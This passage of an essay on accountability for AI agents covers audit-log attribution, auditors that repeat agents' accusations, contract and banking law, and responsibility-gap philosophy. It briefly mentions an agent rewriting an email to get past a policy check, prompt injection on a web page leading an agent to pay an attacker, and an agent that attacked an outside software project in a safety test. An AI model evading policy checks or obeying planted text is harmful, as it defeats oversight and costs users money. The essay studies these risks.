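Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, propose two measures of how well a system's records support this. Attribution completeness (AC) is the share of relevant actions for which an auditor can recover the whole chain, from the agent that acted back to the original principal:

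AC = actions with a fully recovered chain / all relevant actions

Attribution chain depth (ACD) is the average number of links the auditor can recover, counting back from the agent that acted and stopping at the first gap:

ACD = links recovered / all relevant actions

For example, a manager asks agent A for a list of customers who pay late. A passes the task to agent B, and B calls an outside credit service, which returns private data that nobody should have requested. The log contains only B's call. The true chain has three links (B, A and the manager), but the auditor can recover only B. For this call, completeness is 0 and depth is 1. If the log also contained the manager's request but nothing to connect it with B, depth would still be 1.

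High averages can hide such a gap. If the system made nine other calls and recorded all three links for each, its completeness would be 90% and its average depth 2.8, even though the incomplete record is for the call the customers will ask about.

The measures also depend on someone knowing the true chain. Developers know it in a test they set up, but after a real failure, an auditor who has only B's log can't tell whether the log is missing part of the chain or B was acting directly for the company that runs it.

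To close the gap, each party has to record what it received as well as what it did:

| Whose record | What it must contain | What it lets an auditor decide |
|---|---|---|
| Agent A | The manager's identity and mandate, the manager's request, and A's request to B | Whether the manager asked for private data or A added this |
| Agent B | A's identity, the request as it arrived, how B chose the service, the exact query and the answer | Whether B asked for more than A wanted |
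| The credit service | B's identity and permissions, the query and the data released | Whether the service released more than B requested |
| All three | A shared reference number, times, and protection against changes | Whether the records belong to the same task and are still intact |

A signed mandate can link the manager to agent A, but somebody has to pass a reference to the mandate down the chain.

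Missing fields can make even a long log useless. Suppose the company requires a person to approve every request for private data, but its log has no field for approvals. Nian and colleagues would call compliance with this rule undecidable, because nobody can tell whether B obeyed the rule, however many calls the log lists. A log that leaves out failed attempts can also mislead. In another of their examples, a policy check blocks an agent's email, the agent rewrites it, and a person approves the new version. If the log contains only the email that was sent, an auditor can't tell whether the agent worked normally or found a way around the policy.

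The auditor also has to trust that nobody has edited the record. Nian and colleagues distinguish four levels of protection. The lowest lets anyone with access change an entry unnoticed. The second allows new entries but no deletions or reordering. The third ties each entry to the one before it by a hash, so a later change breaks the links that follow. The highest uses digital signatures, which let outsiders check the record without trusting the system that made it. Signing a log after a failure shows only that nobody has changed it since it was signed.

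Good records need not slow agents down much. Nian and colleagues report a typical delay of 8.3 milliseconds from software that checks each tool call before it runs and signs a record of it. These records reliably identified the agent that made the call, but not everyone above it in the chain. In *SARC*, Besanson (2026) proposes "trace trees" that preserve attribution as work passes between agents. His experiments simulated a purchasing task and mainly tested whether the software enforced spending rules.

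If the log is missing, an auditor may still find clues in the text the agents produced. Nian and colleagues tested a method that hides a statistical pattern in each agent's writing. With every label identifying the agents removed, the method attributed text to the right agent 22% to 24% of the time, compared with at most about 4% for other methods. Such a match might provide a lead but not proof, and the method works only if someone set it up before the failure.

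### Auditors that repeat what they are told

In the credit example, the manager's firm might run agent A, a contractor agent B, and a third company the credit service. Each company keeps records of its own systems in its own format and has no general reason to share them, especially as a log may prove that its owner was at fault. Reid and colleagues warn that failures can arise between agents, where no single organisation's controls reach. No single organisation's records cover that area either. Copying an agent's output into an email or a ticket can also remove the data about who produced it.

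Investigators who can't see the logs have to rely on reports in which each company's agent describes what it observed and often where it thinks the problem began. *Audit Without Verification* (Arslan, 2026) tested a model as an investigator working from such reports. Six agents handled a simulated order in turn, from certifying the raw material to receiving the goods at a shop. Arslan planted one defect at one of the first five stages, such as a missing document or a quantity that contradicted earlier figures, and paired each run with a matching run that had no defect.

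Arslan ran 57,600 of these simulated orders with GPT-4.1 mini as the six agents and another 57,600 with Claude Haiku 4.5. Arslan originally hypothesized that agents told they shared responsibility would report fewer problems, especially in chains that involved more companies. The results did not support this hypothesis.

A different model then acted as auditor and had to identify the stage where the defect entered. With GPT-4.1 mini in the chain, the auditor was right 26% of the time when given the agents' reports and 64% when given the original documents. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time. When working from reports, the auditor chose a stage that one of the agents had suggested in 95% of cases. When no agent had suggested the true stage, it was right only 4.1% of the time.

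To find the cause, Arslan deleted one phrase from the reports, "Suspected origin", with the number of the step. Everything else stayed the same.

| Model in the chain | Was the true stage among the agents' suggestions? | Auditor's accuracy with the phrase | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | No | 4.1% | 45.2% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | Yes | 70.5% | 55.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | No | 8.7% | 35.4% |
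| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Yes | 80.6% | 71.6% |

Deleting the phrase helped when the agents were wrong and hurt when they were right. From these figures, deleting it helps overall if the agents miss the true stage more than about a quarter of the time. GPT-4.1 mini's suggestions missed it in 59.5% of cases. Claude Haiku 4.5's missed it in 27%, so the gains and losses almost cancelled out.

The auditor was also bad at rejecting false alarms. It accused nobody in the 7,996 defect-free runs in which every agent stayed silent. But when an agent had wrongly reported a problem, the auditor's seemingly independent investigation repeated the mistake and blamed an innocent party in 34.4% of runs with GPT-4.1 mini and 62.6% with Claude Haiku 4.5.

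Stronger auditors did not remove the problem. When the agents' suggestions were wrong, deleting the phrase raised the accuracy of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 5 by 8.5 to 39 percentage points. In a second simulation, of software delivery, the gains were 48 and 61 points, with no clear loss when the suggestions were right. Both settings were artificial, and Arslan added the deletion test after the original plan. It is still sensible to keep observations and conclusions in separate fields of a report, so that an investigator can withhold the conclusions from the auditor.

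### What shared logs would cost

Companies could avoid much of this by giving an investigator their full logs, but the most useful parts are also the most sensitive. When Chen and colleagues removed only the agents' inputs from their records, the score for finding the step fell from 30% to 19%. It fell to 23% when they removed only the general information about the task and the system, including its design and the agents' instructions. The inputs contain customers' requests and personal details. The instructions and design may have taken a company months to develop, and a competitor could copy them.

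In the Manchester case, the discount company would learn from a shared log that a member of the firm's staff uses a wheelchair. This might have prevented the mistake, but the log could also contain the names and travel plans of the other eleven guests. If the agents had haggled over the price, the firm's log could reveal the most the firm was willing to pay. Nian and colleagues note that detailed audit records can conflict with data-protection rules, such as the European Union's, that require organisations to keep no more personal data than they need.

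One compromise is for each company to keep its own log and give the others only a hash of it at the time. In a dispute, the company shows the log to an arbiter, who checks that it matches the hash. The other companies learn nothing from the hash unless there is a dispute. However, a matching hash doesn't prove the log was complete or true when the company made it. The arrangement also fails if a company refuses to produce its log and nobody can compel it to.

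Companies could also hide names and prices before sharing a log. This protects people's privacy, but an auditor can't check whether an agent passed on a hidden detail. Nian and colleagues leave open which of these methods would preserve enough detail for an audit. They also list as an unsolved problem how several companies could reach a joint finding without any one of them holding the complete record.

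### When no single step was wrong

Even a complete record sometimes shows no single agent at fault. Two agents can fail together because neither does something that would have helped, like the pair that repeatedly failed to log in because neither mentioned the username format. Liao and colleagues handle such loops by choosing the earliest step that started or sustained the repetition. This rule is workable for repairs, but it blames one agent for a misunderstanding that either could have cleared up. *DeFA* (2026) reports that some failures in Who&When Pro have more than one accepted answer. Accepting several answers is more honest than forcing a choice, but less useful to someone who wants to know who should pay for the damage.

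Both definitions of the decisive step fail when many agents act at once. In the case of the five agents that overfished a lake, if an investigator corrects only one agent's catches, the lake still runs short, so nobody's action is decisive. If the investigator may also correct everything that follows, each of the five first catches is decisive, and choosing the earliest doesn't help because they all happened at the same time. Under Chen and colleagues' definition, failure becomes inevitable when the five agents try to take 60 tons from the remaining 40, which identifies the month but not an agent.

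For such outcomes, Nian and colleagues would replace the chain with a graph that records which agents influenced which. For the two shops whose pricing agents settled on $44 for a $36 filter, the graph has an arrow in each direction, because each agent's price affected the other's. An investigator can follow the graph to both shop owners, but it has no rule for dividing the extra $8 between them. The graph may also leave out the person best placed to prevent the harm. For example, a log of the five fishing agents' actions would list every catch but would not show that the lake's operator never set a quota.

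## Who bears the loss under present law and contracts

Knowing which agent made a mistake and which company runs it doesn't determine who pays for the loss. A family may be unable to get its money back even if it has a complete log of what its agent did and everyone agrees on which step went wrong.

Wagman imagines an agent that books a $5,000 family holiday with non-refundable flights for the wrong weekend. The example is a good test because the family had authorised every payment. The agent also accepts a counteroffer from the airline's own agent that leaves out checked bags. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the four tickets cost $2,320, which is $80 less than the airline first asked, and four checked bags will cost $280 at the airport. The family loses $2,320 if it can't travel that weekend, but only $200 (the bag fees minus the discount) if it can rearrange its plans.

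Wagman lists five parties that might bear the loss: the family, if its instruction was unclear; the provider of the model that misunderstood it; the airline, whose agent negotiated the better deal; the platform that ranked the options; and the payment company. She goes too far in writing that no rule decides among them. The airline already has the money, so the loss stays with the family unless the family can show that someone else broke a contract, neglected a duty or misled it.

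### Contracts that no person read

An argument that the family never agreed to these flights would probably fail in the United States. Under section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (1999), a model statute that every state except New York has adopted, two parties' "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no individual knew of the agents' actions or reviewed the terms. The federal E-SIGN Act (2000), which also covers New York, has a similar rule that applies if the agent's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind.

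The Uniform Act defines an electronic agent broadly, as a program that someone uses to start an action or respond to a message without a person's review. Its drafters mostly had simpler software in mind, but in their official comment they foresaw programs that learn from experience and left courts free to extend the definition to them. They also described an electronic agent as a tool whose user is generally responsible for the results.

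Section 14 only establishes that a contract can exist. Section 10 of the act lets an individual undo an error made in dealing with a company's program, if the program gave no chance to correct it and the person reports it promptly and hasn't benefited. This could help a father who types the wrong date into a booking page with no confirmation screen, but it probably doesn't help the family, because it covers the individual's own errors and the agent made this one.

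The general law of mistake might help. In most American states, when only one party is mistaken, that party can escape the contract if the other had reason to know of the mistake, unless the mistaken party had taken on that risk. The outcome would depend on what the two agents wrote to each other. If the family's agent wrote that the trip had to be on the weekend of 12 June, and the airline's agent then sold it seats for the 19th, the airline arguably had reason to know of the mistake. The airline had no way of knowing if the family's agent simply asked for the 19th.

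What a company "knows" is less clear when only its software read the message. Singapore's highest court faced this problem in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), after programs traded cryptocurrencies at about 250 times the market rate and the exchange, Quoine, reversed the trades. Most of the judges looked at what the programmer had known, because his program could do only what he had written. They found he had not known of any mistake, and Quoine lost. This reasoning is hard to apply to a language model, since nobody at the airline wrote its agent's replies.

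The UN's Model Law on Automated Contracting (2024) deals with unexpected behaviour more directly. Between the parties to a contract, an automated system's action normally counts as the action of whoever uses the system. But the other party can't rely on the action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user didn't expect it. The family would again need to show that the airline had seen the right date. They might also struggle to show that a wrong date was unforeseeable, since agents are known to make mistakes. The model law has no force until a country enacts it, and a country may leave parts out.

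The family's best chance may be to notice the mistake quickly, because US transport rules have long required airlines to let customers either hold a fare or cancel without penalty for 24 hours after booking, if the flight is at least a week away.

### Why a software agent is not an agent in law

In law, an agent is someone who has agreed to act for another person or company, the principal, under the principal's control, and who owes the principal loyalty and care. According to the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American law, a computer program cannot be a principal or an agent in this sense. It is an instrument of the person who uses it, even if it malfunctions in ways nobody anticipated. The lawyer David Hoppe likewise writes in *Are Contracts Made by AI Agents Legally Enforceable?* (2026) that American law does not treat AI systems as legal persons, so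 some person or company has to answer for each of their actions.

This leaves the family worse off than if it had used a human travel agent, whom it could have sued for ignoring its instructions. If the human agent had exceeded his authority in a way the airline should have noticed, the contract might not have bound the family. When the agent is software, a court may instead treat the booking as the family's own mistake.

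Courts may still borrow ideas from agency law. PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) summarises an analysis by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz. The firm expects courts to ask whether the person or company that deployed an agent authorised its conduct. This question would be awkward for the family, because the agent booked travel within the $5,000 limit they had authorised.

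### When the airline's agent gets it wrong

Companies also can't avoid liability by blaming their software. In November 2022, after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him he could buy a ticket at the normal price and apply for the reduction within 90 days. Another page on the site stated that the airline didn't grant the reduction after travel, and Air Canada refused to refund the difference.

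In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued in effect that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims, rejected this. It reasoned that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and that a customer had no reason to know that one part was right and another wrong. The tribunal found that Air Canada had negligently misinformed Moffatt and ordered it to pay him C$812.02, including interest and fees.

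The decision doesn't bind other courts, but it suggests what the family would need to prove. If the airline's agent wrote that the price included bags when it didn't, the family has a claim much like Moffatt's. If the airline's agent offered a lower price "without checked bags" and the family's agent accepted, the airline didn't mislead anyone. Moffatt read the false statement himself, but only software read the airline's message to the family, so a court would have to decide whether that counts as reliance by the family.

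The family may also be held responsible for what its own agent writes. In Project Deal, Anthropic's trial market, one agent claimed to have just moved house. If the family's agent falsely said that a grandmother had died to get a cheaper fare, the airline could demand the difference from the family.

### Claims against the provider

The family may recover little from the provider, even though its model got the date wrong. They agreed to the provider's terms of service, and software companies commonly limit what they will pay for mistakes. If the terms limit damages to a year's fees and the agent costs $20 a month, the most the family could recover is $240. If the agent is free, they could recover nothing. According to PYMNTS, Frankfurt Kurnit notes that courts may look critically at such disclaimers if the company in practice designed or controlled the agent.

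Product liability law lets people sue a manufacturer without having a contract with it. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive (2024) explicitly covers software, including AI systems and software that runs in the cloud. It applies to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. A claimant must show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but doesn't have to show that the manufacturer was careless. If technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove, a court may presume that the product was defective, provided a defect appears likely.

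The directive wouldn't help the family, because it doesn't cover purely financial losses. It covers death, injury, damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data that the claimant doesn't use for professional purposes. If the agent had deleted the family's photographs while filing the tickets, the directive could cover the cost of restoring them. American courts generally apply a similar limit, the economic loss rule, under which a buyer who has lost only money must rely on the contract.

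Under California's AB 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system may not defend itself by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The family still needs a valid claim, and the provider can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that the family's instruction was ambiguous. The law also applies to users, so the family couldn't use the autonomy defense either if someone sued them.

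### What the family could recover

A claim against the booking platform is also weak unless the platform misled the family, for example by presenting a paid listing as the best match. The payment company is even better protected. American law limits a credit card holder's liability for unauthorised use to $50, but someone who lets an agent use her card has generally authorised the charge. She can dispute a charge if the seller didn't deliver as agreed, but the airline is ready to fly the family on the date the family's agent chose. If the family had approved the booking in ChatGPT Wallet, they would have even less basis for a dispute.

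| Party | What the family would have to show | Likely result for the trip | What could change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The airline | Its agent misled the family's agent, or the airline had reason to know the date was wrong | It keeps the $2,320 | A message with the right date, or a false statement about bags |
| The provider | It broke its own terms, or a defect caused a kind of loss that the law covers | It pays little or nothing | A promise to cover the agent's mistakes |
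| The platform | Its listing or ranking was misleading | It pays nothing | A wrong fare description, or hidden payment for a higher place in the list |
| The payment company | It took a payment that the family hadn't authorised | It pays nothing | A charge above a limit the family had set |
| The family | Nothing, since the loss is already its own | It loses $2,320, or $200 if it can travel | Cancelling within 24 hours |

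These results are predictions, since cases in which one party's agent deals with another's had not yet fully reached the courts when PYMNTS reported on them in June. The cost of a claim also matters. A family with $2,320 at stake will probably give up if it would have to pay a lawyer $3,000 to prove what information the airline's agent had.

### Unauthorised transfers and shared passwords

An agent with access to a bank account can do more damage than one with a holiday budget. In the United States, Regulation E, which implements the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, limits what consumers lose through unauthorised transfers. If a thief steals a customer's password and she reports it within two business days of finding out, she loses at most $50. If she takes longer, she can lose up to $500, or more if she also takes over 60 days to report a stolen payment that appears on her statement.

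The protection depends on the meaning of "unauthorised". Its definition in Regulation E excludes transfers by a person to whom the customer gave an "access device", unless she has told the bank that the person may no longer make transfers. The official commentary gives the example of a relative or co-worker who takes more than the customer allowed, in which case the customer bears the whole loss.

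An access device can be a code as well as a card, and Wells Fargo's *Online Access Agreement* (2026) includes a username and password in its definition. So a customer who gives her agent her banking password has probably given someone an access device. It isn't clear who received it, because Regulation E defines a "person" as a human or an organisation. A court might decide that she gave access to the agent's provider, or that the agent is her own tool and she made the transfers herself. Either way, she would probably bear the loss from the agent's mistakes.

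Applied to agents, the rules would probably work out as follows:

| What happens | Is the transfer unauthorised? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The agent misreads an instruction and pays the wrong company | Probably not | The customer gave the agent access |
| The agent pays again after the customer has told the bank to refuse its transfers | Probably yes | She has withdrawn the permission |
| A thief steals her password from the provider and empties the account | Probably yes | She gave access to the provider, not to the thief |
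| Planted text on a web page tricks the agent into paying an attacker | Unclear | The attacker never had the password, but neither the customer nor the provider chose the payment |

The last case resembles a scam in which a fraudster persuades a customer to send the money herself, which Regulation E generally treats as authorised. Prompt injection falls between that scam and one in which the fraudster tricks her into revealing her password and makes the transfer himself, which is unauthorised.

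In *Banks are locking out AI Agents and shifting the losses to customers*, the newsletter writer Linas Beliūnas (2026) says that under Regulation E, sharing a password shifts liability from the bank to the customer. This is roughly right for an agent's own mistakes but too broad for thefts by strangers.

### How the banks shut agents out

Banks already had similar rules for other kinds of shared access. A Citibank store-card agreement makes the cardholder pay for purchases by anyone they allow to use the account, even if the cardholder didn't intend to be responsible. An older clause in the contract database Law Insider treats a service that downloads a customer's account data as the customer's agent and makes the customer bear the risk.

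JPMorgan Chase had extended this approach to AI agents by early September 2026. Its *Terms of use* require an AI agent to identify itself at all times and answer truthfully when asked whether it is human. The bank may block any agent at its discretion. Whoever uses an agent is responsible if it misinterprets instructions, does something unintended or exceeds its authority.

Later that month, Meta launched Muse, and banks soon went further. On 14 October, Bank of America told CNBC that it was limiting agents' access to consumer deposits until it had worked out who was liable for payments that an AI authorised (Albu, 2026, *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts*). It wanted a person to approve money leaving an account. JPMorgan said on its quarterly results call that it would block agents from client accounts. Citi said it didn't allow outside agents to log in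 or carry out transactions on its platforms, though customers could still give some services read-only access to their account information.

PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won't Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026) adds that the brokerage Charles Schwab was blocking Muse dozens of times a week. But CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* describes an Axios report that major banks had found outside agents active in customers' accounts. An Axios reporter told CBS that in many cases customers had given the agent their username and password.

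### The November terms

In November, Citi added a section on outside AI agents to its online user agreement. Citi (2026) cautions customers against using such agents but doesn't forbid it, despite the policy it had announced in October. If a customer gives an agent access anyway, Citi treats everything the agent does as authorised by her, even if it contradicts her instructions. If the password then leaks to other people or agents, Citi treats their actions as authorised too.

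These terms also make the customer responsible for monitoring the agent, and Citi disclaims any duty to investigate whether the agent's actions were valid. The definition of an AI agent is broad enough to include software that takes "non-autonomous" action on a customer's behalf, which could describe an ordinary budgeting app. Citi's own AI tools are exempt.

Wells Fargo's *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026) describes changes that took effect on 24 November. Requests made through an outside AI tool "may be treated as if they came directly from you", the customer is responsible for managing the tool's access, and the bank may block some tools. By the end of November, Hindustan Times' *JPMorgan, Citi, Bank of America warn customers they could be liable* (2026) reported similar warnings from three of the largest US banks.

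The new terms resemble the rules for human helpers. Under Wells Fargo's agreement from May, a customer who appoints somebody to use her account is responsible for that person's transactions, "including those you did not want or intend", unless the law prohibits this. But the bank gives the helper a separate username and offers tools to limit what that person can do. For example, a father can let the daughter who looks after his bills see his balance but not move money. An agent that logs in with a customer's own password can do anything the customer can do online, so the customer has the same responsibility but much less control.

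Some of Citi's terms may not be enforceable against consumers. Consumers can't waive their rights under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, and Regulation E requires a bank to investigate when a customer reports an unauthorised transfer. If a thief steals a password from an agent's provider and empties an account, Citi probably can't rely on its terms alone to refuse a refund. The terms on actions that exceed the customer's authority make an exception for applicable law, but the sentence about leaked passwords does not. A customer who reads that sentence may think she has no claim and never make one.

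Businesses have less protection. Regulation E covers only consumer accounts, while Citi's agreement also applies to sole proprietors and other small businesses. A baker whose agent pays a fake flour supplier from the bakery's account would have to rely largely on other commercial law and the bank's contracts.

### Security, liability and idle deposits

The banks have good reasons to be careful. They can check a customer's password but can't see what she told her agent, so they can't tell whether it is following her instructions or has misread them. JPMorgan has warned of "rogue agents" that could number in the thousands. Bank of America wants to avoid cases in which customers can't trace money that an agent has moved. According to Albu, citing the *Financial Times*, regulators privately welcomed the October restrictions, and officials thought the law might need to clarify how customers authorise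 such systems and who is liable for errors.

Banks also stand to lose a lot of money if agents start managing people's savings. The average American checking account pays 0.1% interest, while an agent could automatically move spare cash to accounts paying between 3.3% and 5%. At those rates, $10,000 would earn at least $330 a year instead of $10. Albu describes a report in which the chief economist of the investment firm Apollo calculated that JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that pay no interest. Paying 3% on them would cost $47 billion a year, nearly half of the three banks' combined earnings.

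The economist also presented this as a risk to the wider financial system, because banks use cheap deposits to fund loans. But depositors would receive most of what the banks lost. PYMNTS reports that JPMorgan is building its own product for moving customers' spare cash and that Schwab is introducing its own assistant.

Security and profit both favour keeping outside agents out, so it's unclear from the restrictions which mattered more. Allowing read-only access is consistent with either motive, because an agent that can only view an account can't send money to a thief or move savings to a competitor. Bank of America's work with agent developers on liability rules suggests that at least one bank expects to let outside agents in eventually.

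### The case against the banks' terms

Banks have the strongest case for not covering a loss when the agent itself made the mistake. A bank that receives a valid login and a clear instruction has done its part, and the customer chose the agent. If banks had to refund every payment an agent misjudged, customers who don't use agents would share the cost through higher fees.

Leaked passwords are different because a customer can't inspect how a provider stores her password, whereas a bank can notice that someone is emptying her account from a new device at three in the morning. Making her pay for the theft also gives the bank less reason to watch for it. PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026) reported on 8 December that the state was examining whether major banks were unfairly shifting such losses to customers. The lawyers in Law360's *AI Agents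 Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* expect agents to test the limits of consumer protection law and possibly lead to lawsuits.

However, many customers may be unable to take their dispute to court. Bank of America's *Online Banking Service Agreement* (2026) contains an arbitration clause, which sends disputes to a private decision-maker, and a waiver of class actions. In May, before the dispute over agents, consumer groups condemned the arbitration clause in a letter published as NCLC's *Bank of America Adoption of Forced Arbitration Provisions* (2026), saying it would block customers' access to the courts and to a jury.

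Clauses that bar customers from bringing claims as a group matter more with agents because copies of an agent can all fail in the same way. Suppose a flaw in one popular agent costs 10,000 customers $300 each. Their combined loss of $3 million would be enough to pay for lawyers and technical experts, but a customer claiming alone would have to prove the same flaw to recover $300.

A customer can also lose protection because of how she pays. Zelle, a service for sending money between bank accounts, is meant for people who know each other. PNC's *Zelle Terms of Use* offer no purchase protection for authorised payments and forbid customers from sharing the banking login they use for Zelle, except in situations such as legal guardianship. If the family's agent had paid a holiday landlord this way and the flat had been filthy, the family couldn't have used the dispute process that comes with a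 credit card.

### People who never dealt with the agent

All of these rules are written for cases where the person who lost money had some dealing with the agent, its provider or a bank. But agents can also harm people who had no such dealing. In a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute, an AI agent attacked a real software project run by people who had no part in the test.

Suppose the family's agent also books a dirty hotel and, when the hotel refuses a refund, writes a review warning of bedbugs. It mistakenly posts the review on the page of a guesthouse with the same name in another town, and the guesthouse's owner loses $3,000 in bookings. She has no contract with the family or the provider, so the provider's terms of service don't limit what she can claim, but she also has no contractual promise to enforce.

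The guesthouse owner could sue for defamation, but in the United States a private person usually has to show at least that someone was careless. The family can reply that it asked for a refund and had no reason to expect a review of a different business, and the provider can reply that it tested the agent and had never seen this happen. In California, neither may argue that the agent did it autonomously, but both may still argue that they couldn't have foreseen it. Nobody disputes that the agent caused the loss, but if a court agrees with both the family and the provider, the guesthouse owner bears it.

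Under the EU directive, someone harmed by a product can claim against its manufacturer without having bought or used it. If an agent controlling a neighbour's heating started a fire that spread to their home, for example, they could claim for the damage. The directive doesn't cover purely financial losses, so the guesthouse owner couldn't claim for lost bookings.

Outsiders have a better chance when a specific law protects them. Job applicants don't choose the software that screens them, but anti-discrimination law gives them rights against employers. PYMNTS reports that a court let discrimination claims proceed against Workday, which sells such software, on the theory that its screening tool functioned as an agent of the employers using it. Workday could therefore be liable along with the employers, though the ruling doesn't decide whether anyone discriminated.

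The guesthouse owner also has to find out whom to sue. A bank can require every agent to identify itself and block those that don't, but she sees only a review under a made-up username and may never learn that an agent wrote it.

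## Proposals for making someone answerable

The guesthouse owner who lost $3,000 to a misplaced review may be owed nothing, because neither the family nor the provider could have foreseen what the agent did. Philosophers disagree about whether anyone is morally responsible in such a case. If someone is, the law could make that person pay, but otherwise it needs a justification other than fault for making anyone pay.

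### The argument for a responsibility gap

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) starts from how people usually divide responsibility for a machine. The manual describes how the machine will behave, so an operator who follows it is in control and is responsible for the results. If the machine behaves differently, the manufacturer is responsible. For example, a man who burns down his house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, its maker is responsible.

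Matthias argues that machines that learn break this link between control and responsibility. The first premise below comes from his account of responsibility, and the other five from his conclusion:

1. A person is responsible for what a machine does only if she had enough control over that behaviour.
2. Programmers who train a system, instead of writing its rules, can't read what it has learned or check it for errors.
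3. The system's surroundings shape its behaviour, and nobody can predict everything it will meet there.
4. A system that learns while in use has to make mistakes in order to learn.
5. People often can't supervise the system, because it is too fast, has information they lack, or would cost too much to watch.
6. Society can't do without such systems, because simpler programs can't do the same work.

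The first five premises imply that nobody is responsible for some of these machines' actions. The sixth rules out the obvious solution, a ban. One of Matthias's examples is a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, making him miss an important meeting. The manufacturer may know that 97% of its lifts run almost perfectly, but Matthias doesn't accept that such statistics settle who is responsible for this failure.

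AI agents fit most of this description, but the fourth premise fits them less well. The model inside an agent usually doesn't change while the agent works, although the agent's memory and the text it reads do. A provider can therefore test the same model it will sell, which the maker of the lift could not do.

### Many hands and the nearest human

In a large organisation, many people may contribute to a bad outcome without any of them doing enough to deserve the blame. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in 1980. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) applies it to AI agents and points out that even one agent's action may combine the provider's standing instructions, the user's request, the model's own text and results from tools and other agents.

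A group of agents can vote for something that most of them would reject individually. Suppose three agents have to decide whether to book a hotel, which must be accessible and within budget. The first thinks it is both, the second thinks it is accessible but too expensive, and the third thinks it is affordable but not accessible. If they vote on each requirement separately, the hotel passes both by two votes to one, although the second and third agents would each have rejected it.

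*Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025) cites a proof by Braham and van Hees that, for decisions of this kind, a procedure can rule out both responsibility gaps and fragmented responsibility only if it is a dictatorship, in which one member decides. Responsibility is fragmented, roughly, when different members are responsible for different parts of the outcome. An orchestrator with the final say would be the member who decides, but it is software, so a person or company would still have to answer for it.

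In practice, people often still blame the nearest operator. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) introduced the idea of a moral crumple zone, which protects a system at the expense of its nearest operator, whereas a car's crumple zone protects the driver. Tomašev and colleagues apply the idea to people who oversee AI agents.

Her first case is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away, but the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a key tank. The operators thought there was too much water, so they shut off the emergency pumps. Managers had known for weeks about the clogged pipe that workers were trying to clear when the accident began. Even so, the press blamed human error, and a presidential commission wrote that without human failures the accident would have been minor.

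A bank customer whose contract makes her responsible for monitoring an agent is in a similar position. Elish describes who gets blamed, which doesn't settle who deserves it. But her cases suggest that if a rule requires some human to answer for every agent, that human may be the one with the least control.

### The choice to deploy

Many philosophers reply that someone did have control at an earlier point. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, argue that there are no responsibility gaps, because a harm is either a blameless accident or the indirect fault of designers, manufacturers, regulators or others who made it possible. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, compare this with the case of a drunk man, who may not control what he does but could have prevented it while he was sober. Similarly, a company may be unable to control each action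 of its agent, but it chose to release the agent.

According to this reply, the first premise is false because responsibility requires some control, but not control of the particular action. The next four premises then count against the company, because if it knew that nobody could predict or supervise the agent, it knowingly took that risk.

Matthias anticipated part of this reply. He concedes in a footnote that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling lifts without a proper warning of the dangers. He calls this a different point and adds that there may have been no safe alternative, so his argument also depends on the sixth premise. That premise is plausible for his example of a program that diagnoses lung cancer in rural areas that have no experienced pathologist. It is much weaker for a shopping agent, since people can still book their own flights.

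This reply still leaves some harms for which no one is to blame. If a provider tested its agent well, warned its users and released it for a good reason, a rare mistake may be an accident. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks accept this, and want developers and regulators to concentrate on "control gaps", where a machine has less moral control than it should and so exposes people to unacceptable risks. Closing these gaps would prevent some harms, but it wouldn't compensate the guesthouse owner for hers.

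Kiener argues in *AI and Responsibility* (2024) that when AI causes harm, too many people are responsible, not too few. He thinks anyone who causes a harm they had a duty to guard against owes the victim an explanation, even if they did nothing wrong. A lorry driver who runs over a child through bad luck should explain to the parents what happened, and it would be callous of him to say it had nothing to do with him. If software was driving, its engineers, testers and designers may all owe an explanation. But someone who took proper care may still owe no compensation, so Kiener establishes only the first half of accountability, the duty to explain.

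### Agents with different principals

When agents from several principals interact, the third premise of the argument for a gap becomes more convincing, because a provider can test its own agent but not every agent it will meet. However, each principal chose to deploy an agent. When two shops' pricing agents settle on $44 for a $36 filter, both owners took the risk of using such an agent, so the reply applies to both.

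Shared resources are a harder case because both indirect blame and Kiener's duty to explain depend on someone having caused the harm. In the lake example, no agent could have prevented the shortage alone, so each principal can deny having caused it. They could do so even if every agent were perfectly predictable. The principals might share the blame for not agreeing on a quota, but strangers whose agents happen to meet may have had no chance to agree on one.

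Veluwenkamp and Hindriks also distinguish a true gap from a case where someone is to blame but nobody can find out who. Many failures involving several companies are probably of the second kind. Solozobov lists six kinds of record needed to reconstruct a decision. By his analysis, which he didn't test on real systems, a program with fixed rules can supply five in full, while a system of AI agents can supply none. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) similarly concludes that responsibility is "neither clearly attributable nor enforceable under current designs", which leaves open that better designs could help.

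The law can make someone pay without settling this dispute. Matthias himself notes that societies use taxes and insurance to spread the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault. The proposals below differ in who would pay and what the victim would have to prove.

### Strict liability for the deployer

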